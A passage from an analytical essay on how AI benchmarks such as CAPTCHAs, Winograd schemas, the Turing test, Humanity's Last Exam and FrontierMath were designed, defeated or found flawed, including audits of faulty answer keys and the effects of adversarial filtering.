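The method compares the distorted picture with every picture in the collection and picks at random among the ones the program calls a match. Because even rare false matches add up in a large collection, a program that passes MATCHA 99% of the time is guaranteed to find the right original among 1,000 pictures only 4.7% of the time. That is much better than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low to count as solving the problem.

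A model can also learn to pass by training on the puzzles, without much general progress. *CaptchaArena* trained a small model on its puzzle types and raised the model's score from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above the best general-purpose model tested. Before training, the small model had submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts, so much of the gain may have come from learning to finish the task, not from seeing better. Chollet's objection to Deep Blue, that skill at a known task can grow without general ability, applies here too.

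The Bingo puzzles were broken differently, as a side effect of general advances in AI. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are general-purpose models, and their progress at reading screens and reasoning about pictures was useful far beyond CAPTCHAs. The win-win argument was right that a break can be a sign of real progress. But CAPTCHAs were also supposed to drive that progress, and in this case they probably contributed little.

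### How far a website can raise the difficulty

If attackers learn to factor 1024-bit numbers, cryptographers can switch to 2048-bit ones, which gives the honest user's computer somewhat more work but makes the attacker's task vastly harder. Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that AI problems have no such *security parameter*, a number that designers can raise to make the problem harder. They proposed using several puzzles instead. If the best program passes 10% of the time, it will pass two puzzles in a row only 1% of the time. In theory this works for any gap between the success rates of people and programs, as long as the website sets enough puzzles and allows for some mistakes. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long.

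The 2026 results show that a website needs far fewer puzzles when the gap between people and programs is wide. If it required three correct motion puzzles in a row, GPT-5.4 would get through 0.9% of the time and people 98.8%, assuming that each puzzle is an independent trial. With the puzzles in *CaptchaArena*, it would take 14 in a row to keep the specially trained model below 1%, and more than half of people would fail too. To let through 99% of people and at most 1% of the model's attempts, the website would have to set 57 puzzles and allow eight mistakes. No visitor would sit through a test nearly that long, though the website could shorten it by using only the puzzles that are hardest for programs.

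Harder puzzles have the same limit, because they often trouble people too. The trained model passed less than 40% of the time on seven of the 20 puzzle types in MCA-Bench, but on six of those seven, people passed only 74–80.5% of the time. In the paper's summary, the model scores above 96% on simple tasks and as low as 2.5% on complex ones, though the detailed results include a score of 1.5% on a jigsaw puzzle. People solved that jigsaw 80.5% of the time, so it would stop nearly every attempt by the model and about one in five by people. GPT-4o, Seed1.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested without extra training, did no better on it. All of these models are older than those in the 2026 studies.

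*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can see figures hidden in pictures. On the two types of image where models did worst, the best model scored 8.4% and 5.0%. People did much better, at 82.9% and 80.0%, but still made mistakes. On another type, the best model scored 88.2% and people scored 71.4%.

Websites can ease this problem by allowing a second attempt. On the MCA-Bench jigsaw, a second try raised people from 80.5% to 98.0% but left the trained model at 1.5%, apparently because people had only slipped the first time and the model couldn't do the task. The motion puzzles show that designers can still find tasks that people do almost perfectly and the tested agents can't do at all. But designers have to invent a new task each time models learn the old one, whereas a cryptographer only has to lengthen a key. An average success rate of 99% can also hide people who always fail. The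 2003 paper warned that colour-blind visitors might do badly on some tests, and that puzzles based on sight or hearing exclude people who lack that sense.

All of this assumes that a program is solving the puzzle. The motion study's definition of an attacker excludes human help. But a spammer can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, and they will pass at the human rate however hard the puzzle is for machines. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise of a CAPTCHA as "economic rather than cryptographic", since it imposes a cost on anyone who acts at machine speed. On that view, the wages of hired solvers limit the cost of an attack. A website can raise that limit by making its puzzles slower to solve, but then every honest visitor spends the extra time too.

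## Winograd schemas, pronoun questions meant to require common sense

The CAPTCHA takes part of its name from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. From 1991 to 2019, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot. It also offered larger prizes for passing versions of the test, but *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that no chatbot met the conditions.

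Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, wanted a test that was easier to grade than the Turing test and harder to cheat. To pass the Turing test, a machine has to lie about its height and weight, because it has neither, as Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023) point out in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*. In 2014, a few years after Levesque proposed his alternative, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which probably made the judges more forgiving.

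Language models have since passed more demanding versions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of five-minute games, and GPT-5 in 59% of fifteen-minute games. Both models were told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without those instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their judges spotted the older GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. But Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit when testing ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, and only 17 of 36 judges identified it. Speech seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. It is less clear what a pass means. Jones and Bergen's judges asked about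 knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque's best-known example is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

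"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Most readers don't notice the ambiguity, apparently because they know how size affects whether one thing fits inside another. Levesque called such a pair a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd. Winograd's 1972 thesis has a similar pair, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it.

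Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions for a schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain the same two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Changing the special word changes what the pronoun naturally refers to.
4. Basic word meanings don't rule out either answer. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant fails, because pills can't be pregnant.
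5. Words that often appear together don't give the answer away. A racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going fast fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily.

The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and offers the two nouns as possible answers. A program that always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" to both trophy sentences and get only one right. Any rule that ignores the special word also gets one sentence right in each pair, so its expected score is exactly 50%.

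Pairing does not remove clues in the special word itself, such as "fast" in the racecar sentence. Conditions 4 and 5 were meant to do that. Levesque thought the schemas would then be hard because a program would need common sense to answer them. They drew on many kinds of everyday knowledge, such as how to unstack sacks of food, what a pillar hides from view and how people feel when someone pays for their education.

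### From near chance to 90%

Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 and published it in 2011 with 18 schemas. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the others. Researchers usually report results on WSC273, a set of 273 sentences. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy, which Lo and colleagues put at 92–96%.

The only contest took place in 2016, at the AI conference IJCAI. Six programs answered 60 pronoun questions from a qualifying set, which the organisers had collected from published texts because schemas were hard to write. The best program scored 58%. Most entrants had given their programs the facts needed for the published examples, but those facts were useless for new ones. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

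A lack of usable knowledge held those programs back more than weak reasoning did. One reasoning program solved 84.2% of schema sentences when its designer prepared the sentences and the background knowledge by hand. The program solved fewer than half when software processed the sentences instead.

Language models avoided this problem because they learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. A common way to use one on a schema is to replace the pronoun with each candidate noun c and add up the log-probabilities of the words that follow:

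score(c) = Σ log P(wᵢ | all earlier words, with c in place of the pronoun)

In the trophy example, the program compares how probable "is too large" is after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase". It picks the noun with the higher score, without needing a hand-written rule about sizes.

Kocijan and colleagues collected the results, including these:

| Date | System | Score on WSC273 |
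|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that search for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

The early gains are less impressive than they look because the test has only 273 sentences. If ten programs guess at random, the best has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%.

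*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on pronoun questions similar to the schemas. The November system started from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and used a much larger set of questions called WinoGrande. Both the model and the training questions changed, so the two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

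WinoGrande was meant to be a harder successor to Levesque's test. Paid crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and adversarial filtering removed those that simple classifiers could solve easily. People scored 94% on the result, and the best program scored 79.1%. But the new questions were also good training material, and training on them produced the 90.1% on Levesque's test, reported in the same paper. By 2021 another system had reached about 91% on WinoGrande.

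The program's score of 90.1% was roughly human level. People scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas in one study, and 86.5% on WSC273 in another that didn't describe its method. With 273 sentences, the standard error of the program's score is about 1.8 points, so the difference from 92.1% could easily be due to chance. By that standard the challenge lasted about nine years from Levesque's proposal, and programs made most of their progress in the last two.

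### What the designers got wrong

Kocijan and colleagues published a post-mortem of the challenge in 2022. Kocijan had helped beat the test, and two of his co-authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop it. They concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense.

The designers had expected schemas to be easy to write, but Davis managed about three an hour, and many promising ideas failed. In one, Tom's books are full of mistakes, and some of "them" are quite foolish in one version and quite worthless in the other. He had to drop it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book".

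Checking whether a schema met the conditions was also hard. For condition 5, somebody has to choose a collection of text to count words in, and Google, the designers' original suggestion, can return different results to different users. Other researchers later judged that 37 of the 273 sentences failed this condition. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which people say far more often about roofs than about trees.

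These flawed sentences can't explain the high scores by themselves. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the other 236 would average only 57%. A separate analysis in 2021 also attributed the high scores to lenient scoring and knowledge leaked from the training data, and found that scores fell significantly after correcting for these problems. But it covered only systems trained on labelled examples, so it didn't address GPT-3's result. Models that answered schemas correctly often failed to pick the right explanation for their answers.

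Kocijan and colleagues drew four lessons:

- Researchers should be cautious about using a narrow task as a proxy for a broad ability. The designers had good arguments that solving schemas would require common sense, and even general intelligence, but not good enough ones.
- A machine may not need the method that people use. The designers reasoned from how they themselves understood the sentences.
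- A test should cover as much of the target ability as possible. The schemas barely touched on ethics, beliefs about other people's beliefs, or practical crafts such as knitting.
- Tests that are easy to grade are often less conclusive. The designers decided not to ask for explanations because they had no clear way to mark them.

Several colleagues had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract engineers with "clever tricks" for one narrow type of sentence, who would not address the problem of understanding language. That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources, which is roughly what Kocijan did. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would really believe a program was intelligent if it solved the schemas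 and did nothing else. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, and in 2015 Dan Weld warned that researchers would game any narrow test.

Kocijan and colleagues conceded that all five had been right. But Hofstadter's warning fits the fine-tuned systems of 2019 better than it fits GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text in general, and it came within two points of the best fine-tuned system without special training on pronouns.

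### Had the models learned some common sense?

GPT-3's result supports a more generous reading, that language models had acquired part of the ability the designers wanted to test. But GPT-3 might have seen the answers during training. The schemas had been online for years, and Gevers, De Marez and colleagues note in *WinoWhat* (2025) that one large public collection of training text contains 58.2% of them.

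But memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation. GPT-3 also scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, close to the fine-tuned system's 79.1%, and Gevers and colleagues found only 1.7% of WinoGrande's validation questions in the same public collection. In June 2019 a fine-tuned system scored 89.0% on WNLI, another version of the challenge, whose test questions came from previously unreleased schemas.

The designers' lesson about methods can also support the generous reading. If machines can solve a problem in their own way, failing to reason like people is weak evidence that they lack the relevant knowledge. A model that gets both trophy sentences right has learned something about size and fitting, or at least about how people write about them. Kocijan and colleagues accepted that models had learned such patterns of language but doubted that a model could use them for anything except pronouns.

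Two studies from 2025 found weaknesses in the models of the time. Gevers and colleagues reworded the questions so that the missing noun came at the end. The accuracy of the open model LLaMA 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original schema sentences, and from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande's validation questions. The larger drop on the older, more widely copied sentences suggests that memory helped there. But the rewording also changed the scoring, which now compared the probabilities of the two nouns instead of the words after them. Gevers and colleagues suspected that this caused part of the drop.

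In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) avoided that complication by putting the questions to leading models directly. They checked 200 of the schema questions and removed five bad ones. Most of the models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, got one simple question wrong. In that question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. "It" is the coffee, but the models answered "the pen", probably because pens and ink so often appear together. Condition 5 was meant to block this kind of shortcut, although here the shortcut led to the wrong answer.

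One question is a much smaller failure than those Kocijan and colleagues described in 2022, when they wrote that language models often gave nonsensical answers. They suggested that a better test might have a program carry out a new task from verbal instructions, or let people question it interactively. Models have since done well at both kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra learned to play ARC-AGI-3's games without any instructions, and judges in the Turing test studies could ask whatever they liked. In the Finnish study, judges who looked for signs of physical or sensory experience did no better than chance, though they made only 14 such judgments.

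None of this measures common sense directly, but it would be surprising if today's leading models could use their knowledge of the world only to resolve pronouns. The designers were right that a high score on the schemas doesn't prove common sense. Their broader claim, that there was little evidence of consistent common-sense reasoning in machines, was reasonable in 2022 but is now out of date. The 2019 systems are harder to judge because they had been fine-tuned for this one task.

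A cleaner comparison of the two readings would use schemas that no model has seen. Davis wrote 60 in 2015 and had not published them by 2022. Researchers could give a model both sentences of each pair and count the pair only if both answers are right. A rule that ignores the special word would score zero, and random guessing would score 25%. Researchers could also reword the sentences while keeping the scoring the same, which would show whether the drop Gevers and colleagues found came from the wording.

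The most informative experiment would test the same fact in different tasks. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about objects and containers apply whether someone is interpreting the trophy sentence, following a video of someone packing, planning how to load a box or programming a robot to load it. A model that has learned part of common sense should tend to get the same facts right in the schemas and in the other tasks. If it has learned only how pronouns behave, its success on a schema should do little to predict its success elsewhere.

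## Humanity's Last Exam and other tests built from questions models failed

Syed, von Ahn and Levesque each began with an idea about what machines lacked. A designer can instead try many questions on current models and keep the ones they get wrong. This is called *adversarial filtering*, and WinoGrande used it to remove easy sentences. The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from January 2025. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it at launch.

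A filtered test always starts with low scores because its designer has removed the questions that models answered correctly. It takes some work to tell how much of a low score comes from difficulty and how much from selection.

### How filtering lowers a score

In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write candidate questions and an answer key.
2. Run one or more current models on every question.
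3. Throw out each question that a model answers correctly.
4. Ask people to check the remaining questions, and publish the ones that pass.

This exaggerates the difficulty of the test, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a designer has 10,000 candidate questions. A model always gets 6,000 of them right, always gets another 2,000 wrong, and gets the other 2,000 right half the time. In one filtering run, it fails the 2,000 it always gets wrong and about 1,000 of those it gets right half the time. The designer keeps these 3,000 questions, on which the model has just scored 0%. If the designer runs the same model on them again, it will get about 500 right, a score of about 17%.

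More filtering runs shrink the effect. If questions are kept only when the model fails them four times in a row, about 125 coin-flip questions remain alongside the 2,000 impossible ones, and the model scores about 3% on a fifth run.

Extra runs don't make comparisons with other models fair, however. A second model that also averages 70% on the whole stock, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 70% on the filtered questions. It would look far better than the first model, even though the two are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual distortion is smaller, but it always counts against the models used for filtering.

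### SWAG, HellaSwag and the Inverse Scaling Prize

Rowan Zellers and three colleagues introduced adversarial filtering under that name in August 2018, with a test called SWAG. Each of its 113,000 questions describes a moment from a video, such as a woman opening the hood of a car, and offers four continuations, one real and three written by a language model. The team generated far more wrong endings than it needed and trained simple classifiers to tell them from real ones. It then replaced the endings that the classifiers spotted easily and repeated the process with new classifiers. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best existing program scored 59%.

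In October 2018, Google's BERT scored 86.3%, slightly above the 85.0% of a single expert but below the 88% that people reached when five of them answered each question.

Zellers and his colleagues then found that BERT still got about 75% when they showed it only the four endings, without the description. It had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. The filter had removed the clues that the 2018 classifiers could detect, but BERT found others. In May 2019 the team published a successor, HellaSwag, with a better text generator and BERT itself as the filter. BERT's score fell to 47.3%, while people scored 95.6%. The team proposed filtering each new generation of benchmarks against the latest models. HellaSwag lasted longer than SWAG, but in March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4.

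A group of AI safety researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. A downward trend across several models is less likely to be luck than a single wrong answer, and it seemed likely to continue with the next model. The judges chose eleven winning tasks. In one, the model has to say whether a person who took a bet with bad odds and won had made a good decision. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome.

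Google researchers then tried the eleven tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four of them. On six, it fell at first and then rose again. GPT-4 later answered nearly all of the betting questions correctly. The judges had selected tasks on which performance declined over the range of model sizes that existed in 2022, and on most of them the decline stopped outside that range.

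### Who wrote the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described the test as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), called it "expert-level" instead of "final".

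Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Each question needed one short, definite answer that was hard to find with a web search. About 24% are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and about 14% include an image.

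The exam covers more than a hundred subjects and emphasizes mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew. A third involves translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone (University of Sydney, 2026).

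When a contributor submitted a question to Humanity's Last Exam, the website first tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

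Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a smaller group of trusted reviewers made the final choice. The guidelines estimated three to five minutes per question, and reviewers did not have to confirm an answer if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for a graduate-level question. Phan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. After publication they paid people to report errors, had students solve a sample in full, and removed questions that models could answer only with a search engine. They settled on the final 2,500 questions on April 3, 2025, according to the organisers' leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

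### What the launch scores measured

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the full exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues said the low scores were "partially by design" and warned readers not to treat small changes near zero as progress.

Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam. If they all had five options, someone who guessed on them and left the rest blank would expect to score a fifth of 24%, or 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. Some questions have more options, so the expected score from guessing is a little lower, but GPT-4o's 2.7% probably reflects how the organisers picked the questions more than what it knew.

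Models that had not been used to filter the questions did surprisingly well. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) lists Llama 3.2 90B at 5.5% and Claude 3 Opus at 4.0%, while GPT-4o scored 2.3% on the text questions in the paper. Few people at the time would have called either model better than GPT-4o. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text questions and o1 scored 7.8%, although the two were roughly comparable on other hard tests. The use of o1 as a filter probably explains part of that gap.

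The selection also raises the exam's other main measure, *calibration error*, which compares how confident a model says it is with how often it is right. A model that says it is 80% sure of 1,000 answers and gets 800 of them right is perfectly calibrated, but if a filter keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, the same model is 80% sure and always wrong. All the models at launch had calibration errors above 70%, which the organisers took as a sign of hallucination. The models of early 2025 were overconfident on other tests too, but this exam would have made even a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

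The questions are still hard. A person without specialist training could answer very few of them, and new models failed most of them for at least a year. The filter mainly distorted the starting scores, so the first few points of improvement are the least informative.

### Scores with and without tools

Searching the web and running code helps a model on an exam of obscure facts and long calculations. The organisers' leaderboard lists scores for models tested without tools. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects the scores that developers report for models that use tools.

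| Date | A leading result without tools | A leading result with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1, 8.0% | OpenAI Deep Research, 26.6% |
| Around the end of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3% | Zoom Federated AI, 53.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 48.4% | Poetiq Meta-System, 55.0% |
| Autumn 2026 | Top of the organisers' leaderboard, 54.8% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 70.0% |

Google reported the 48.4% itself. Progress looked slower on the organisers' own tests. Scale AI's leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3% on May 1, 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The 70.0% comes from the launch table for Kimi K3.1 Pro, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and recorded in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* in October 2026. The previous high in Zoom AI's list was 64.7%, for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

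At launch, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. With tools, GPT-5.2 Pro reached exactly 50.0% on December 11, and Zoom's system passed that mark with 53.0% on December 29. Without tools, models fell well short. On February 2, 2026, the top score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was still Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3%, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026).

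The date also depends on which questions count. In July 2025, Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% with tools on the text questions alone, but 44.4% on the full exam.

Scores with tools carry an extra risk of contamination. The questions and answers are public, and search engines have indexed copies of them, so an agent can come across the answers while researching a question. Zoom AI marks the systems whose developers mention some filtering of search results, but warns that blocking a single website is not enough. A high score with tools can therefore reflect good research, fast calculation or finding the published answers, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

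The organisers kept a private set of similar questions to check whether models were overfitting to the public ones. Scores on the private set could resolve much of the doubt about contamination, at least for runs without tools, but Scale Labs does not publish them.

The exam still separates the best models when they work without tools. The top score on the organisers' leaderboard is 54.8% and the fifth is 44.5%. These scores give about 0.34 on the saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues used, which counts 0.7 or more as highly saturated. The organisers stated no score at which models would have beaten the exam, and the paper gives no human baseline. Any one expert would know only a few of the subjects, so a baseline would need a large team with a specialist for each field.

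### The disputed answer keys

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and its own AI system to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

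Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 200 questions and let the questions' original authors respond. After the first audit, they removed or revised problematic types of question. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%.

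They gave three reasons why an outside audit might find more faulty questions. A reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the answer, and their own 18% figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to reject a question. Some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often struggle to verify by searching the literature. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, which may not be strictly correct.

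The first reason is good and explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The appeal to laboratory experience is weaker. It may well be true of particular questions, but an answer that outsiders struggle to check is a poor basis for grading, and the organisers had promised questions whose answers were "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The sample was also only 200 questions, so the rate of 15.4% has a margin of error of about five points either way.

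*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, later found a similar error rate in physics. The study needed questions with reliable answers, but of 99 physics questions reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. It also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumes ten million, but one million is just as standard, and a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

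*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, covered the whole exam. It used outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by the team's own specialists. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

More than 27% of the exam is sound. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores. "Uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide, especially in engineering and the humanities.

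A better estimate, based on the paper's scores, is that the audit found a fault that could affect scoring in roughly a quarter of the text questions. On the text questions whose wording or answer the team changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On all the text questions, it gained just under 10 points. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also give 26%.

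Some of these faults were only formatting errors, but others were plain mistakes. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the larger model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The answer key listed less than 100% of the time, because different hardware routines round numbers slightly differently. In theory the answer is 100%, and the team corrected the key.

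The 26% figure warrants caution. The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models to flag suspicious answers and suggest corrections. This could have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give. The experts made the final decisions, but an independent audit without models would be more convincing.

### Why filtering collects wrong answers

The exam's high error rate is partly a result of its design. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question passes the filter. Let q be the share of candidate questions with a wrong key, and s the share of sound questions that get through. If models never happen to give the wrong answer in the key, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

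q / (q + (1 − q)s)

In the earlier example, 30% of the questions survived. If 2% of the keys had been wrong at the start, 6.4% would be wrong in the finished test, about three times the original share.

The filter for Humanity's Last Exam was stricter, and only 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) passed it. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, they would account for 2,100 questions, or about 16% of the ones that reached human reviewers. This calculation is rough, because contributors may have submitted the same question several times with small changes. But it shows that fairly careful contributors could have produced an exam with the error rates that the audits found, especially when reviewers had only a few minutes for each question.

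Zhai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the repaired questions, and its results imply a score of about 40% on the untouched ones. So the repaired questions were, if anything, easier than the rest, as one would expect if many of them had survived the filter only because their keys were wrong. But the data don't rule out a key biased towards models' answers, which would produce the same pattern.

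### Where the real ceiling is

If the organisers' 15.4% is right and every disputed answer is wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. If Zhai and colleagues are right about the 26%, the maximum score is lower. A perfect solver would get the 74% of questions that they left unchanged, plus the faulty ones whose original answer was correct anyway. The best model in their study matched the original key on about 20% of the faulty questions, which would add around five points. The maximum would then be between 74% and 79%, or lower if many of the uncertain questions also have wrong keys.

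Recent scores are higher when measured against these ceilings. The 54.8% without tools corresponds to about 65% of the sound questions if the ceiling is 85%, and between 69% and 74% under the stricter audit. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 70.0% with tools corresponds to at least 83%, and possibly more than 90%. Models with tools may therefore have little room left to improve on the exam, even though the raw score suggests that they still fail three questions in ten.

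Errors in an exam's answer key can help show whether a model has seen the key. A model that solves the problems itself should almost never give the key's wrong answers, except where the mistake is easy to make. If a model scored 95% on the original exam, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the key. Researchers could test this by counting how often a model gives the old, wrong answers to questions that auditors have corrected.

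### Replacing the questions

The organisers planned for the exam to become obsolete. They maintain a revised version, HLE-Rolling, that researchers can switch to once models reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. The September 17, 2026 release included a year of corrections and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set.

The corrections should raise scores, and replacing easy questions with harder ones should lower them. If "easy" means that current models answer a question correctly, replacing those questions is another round of adversarial filtering, and models whose answers influenced the choice will again look worse than equally good models whose answers didn't. A lower score on HLE-Rolling than on the original would not show that a model had got worse, and a later rise in scores would partly be the same rebound as in the example of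 the 3,000 questions.

The testing company Artificial Analysis has also replaced the full exam in its overall index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the full exam as a legacy test.

Google researchers have also looked for model failures on tasks that are simple for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 such tasks, chosen partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. When the test came out in November 2026, the top five models already got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single attempt.

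The researchers therefore also measured consistency. They grouped the prompts into families of four related versions and required a model to succeed on every attempt at every version. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts right only 89% of the time. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

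## FrontierMath, unpublished problems hard for mathematicians

Mathematics should make a good exam because a long argument can end in a single number that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, relied on this when it launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes several hundred new problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve.

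### Answers that are hard to guess

Contributors had to write problems that nobody had published. Each answer is a whole number or another exact object, such as a matrix, that a program can compare with the answer key. Problems also had to be "guessproof", so reviewers checked that someone would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

One published sample problem defines a sequence of whole numbers by a fixed rule that gives each term from earlier ones. The solver must find a prime p for which the sequence is *p-adically continuous*. In p-adic arithmetic, two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. For p = 5, the numbers 1 and 126 are close because they differ by 125, or 5³. A sequence is p-adically continuous if terms at close positions always have close values.

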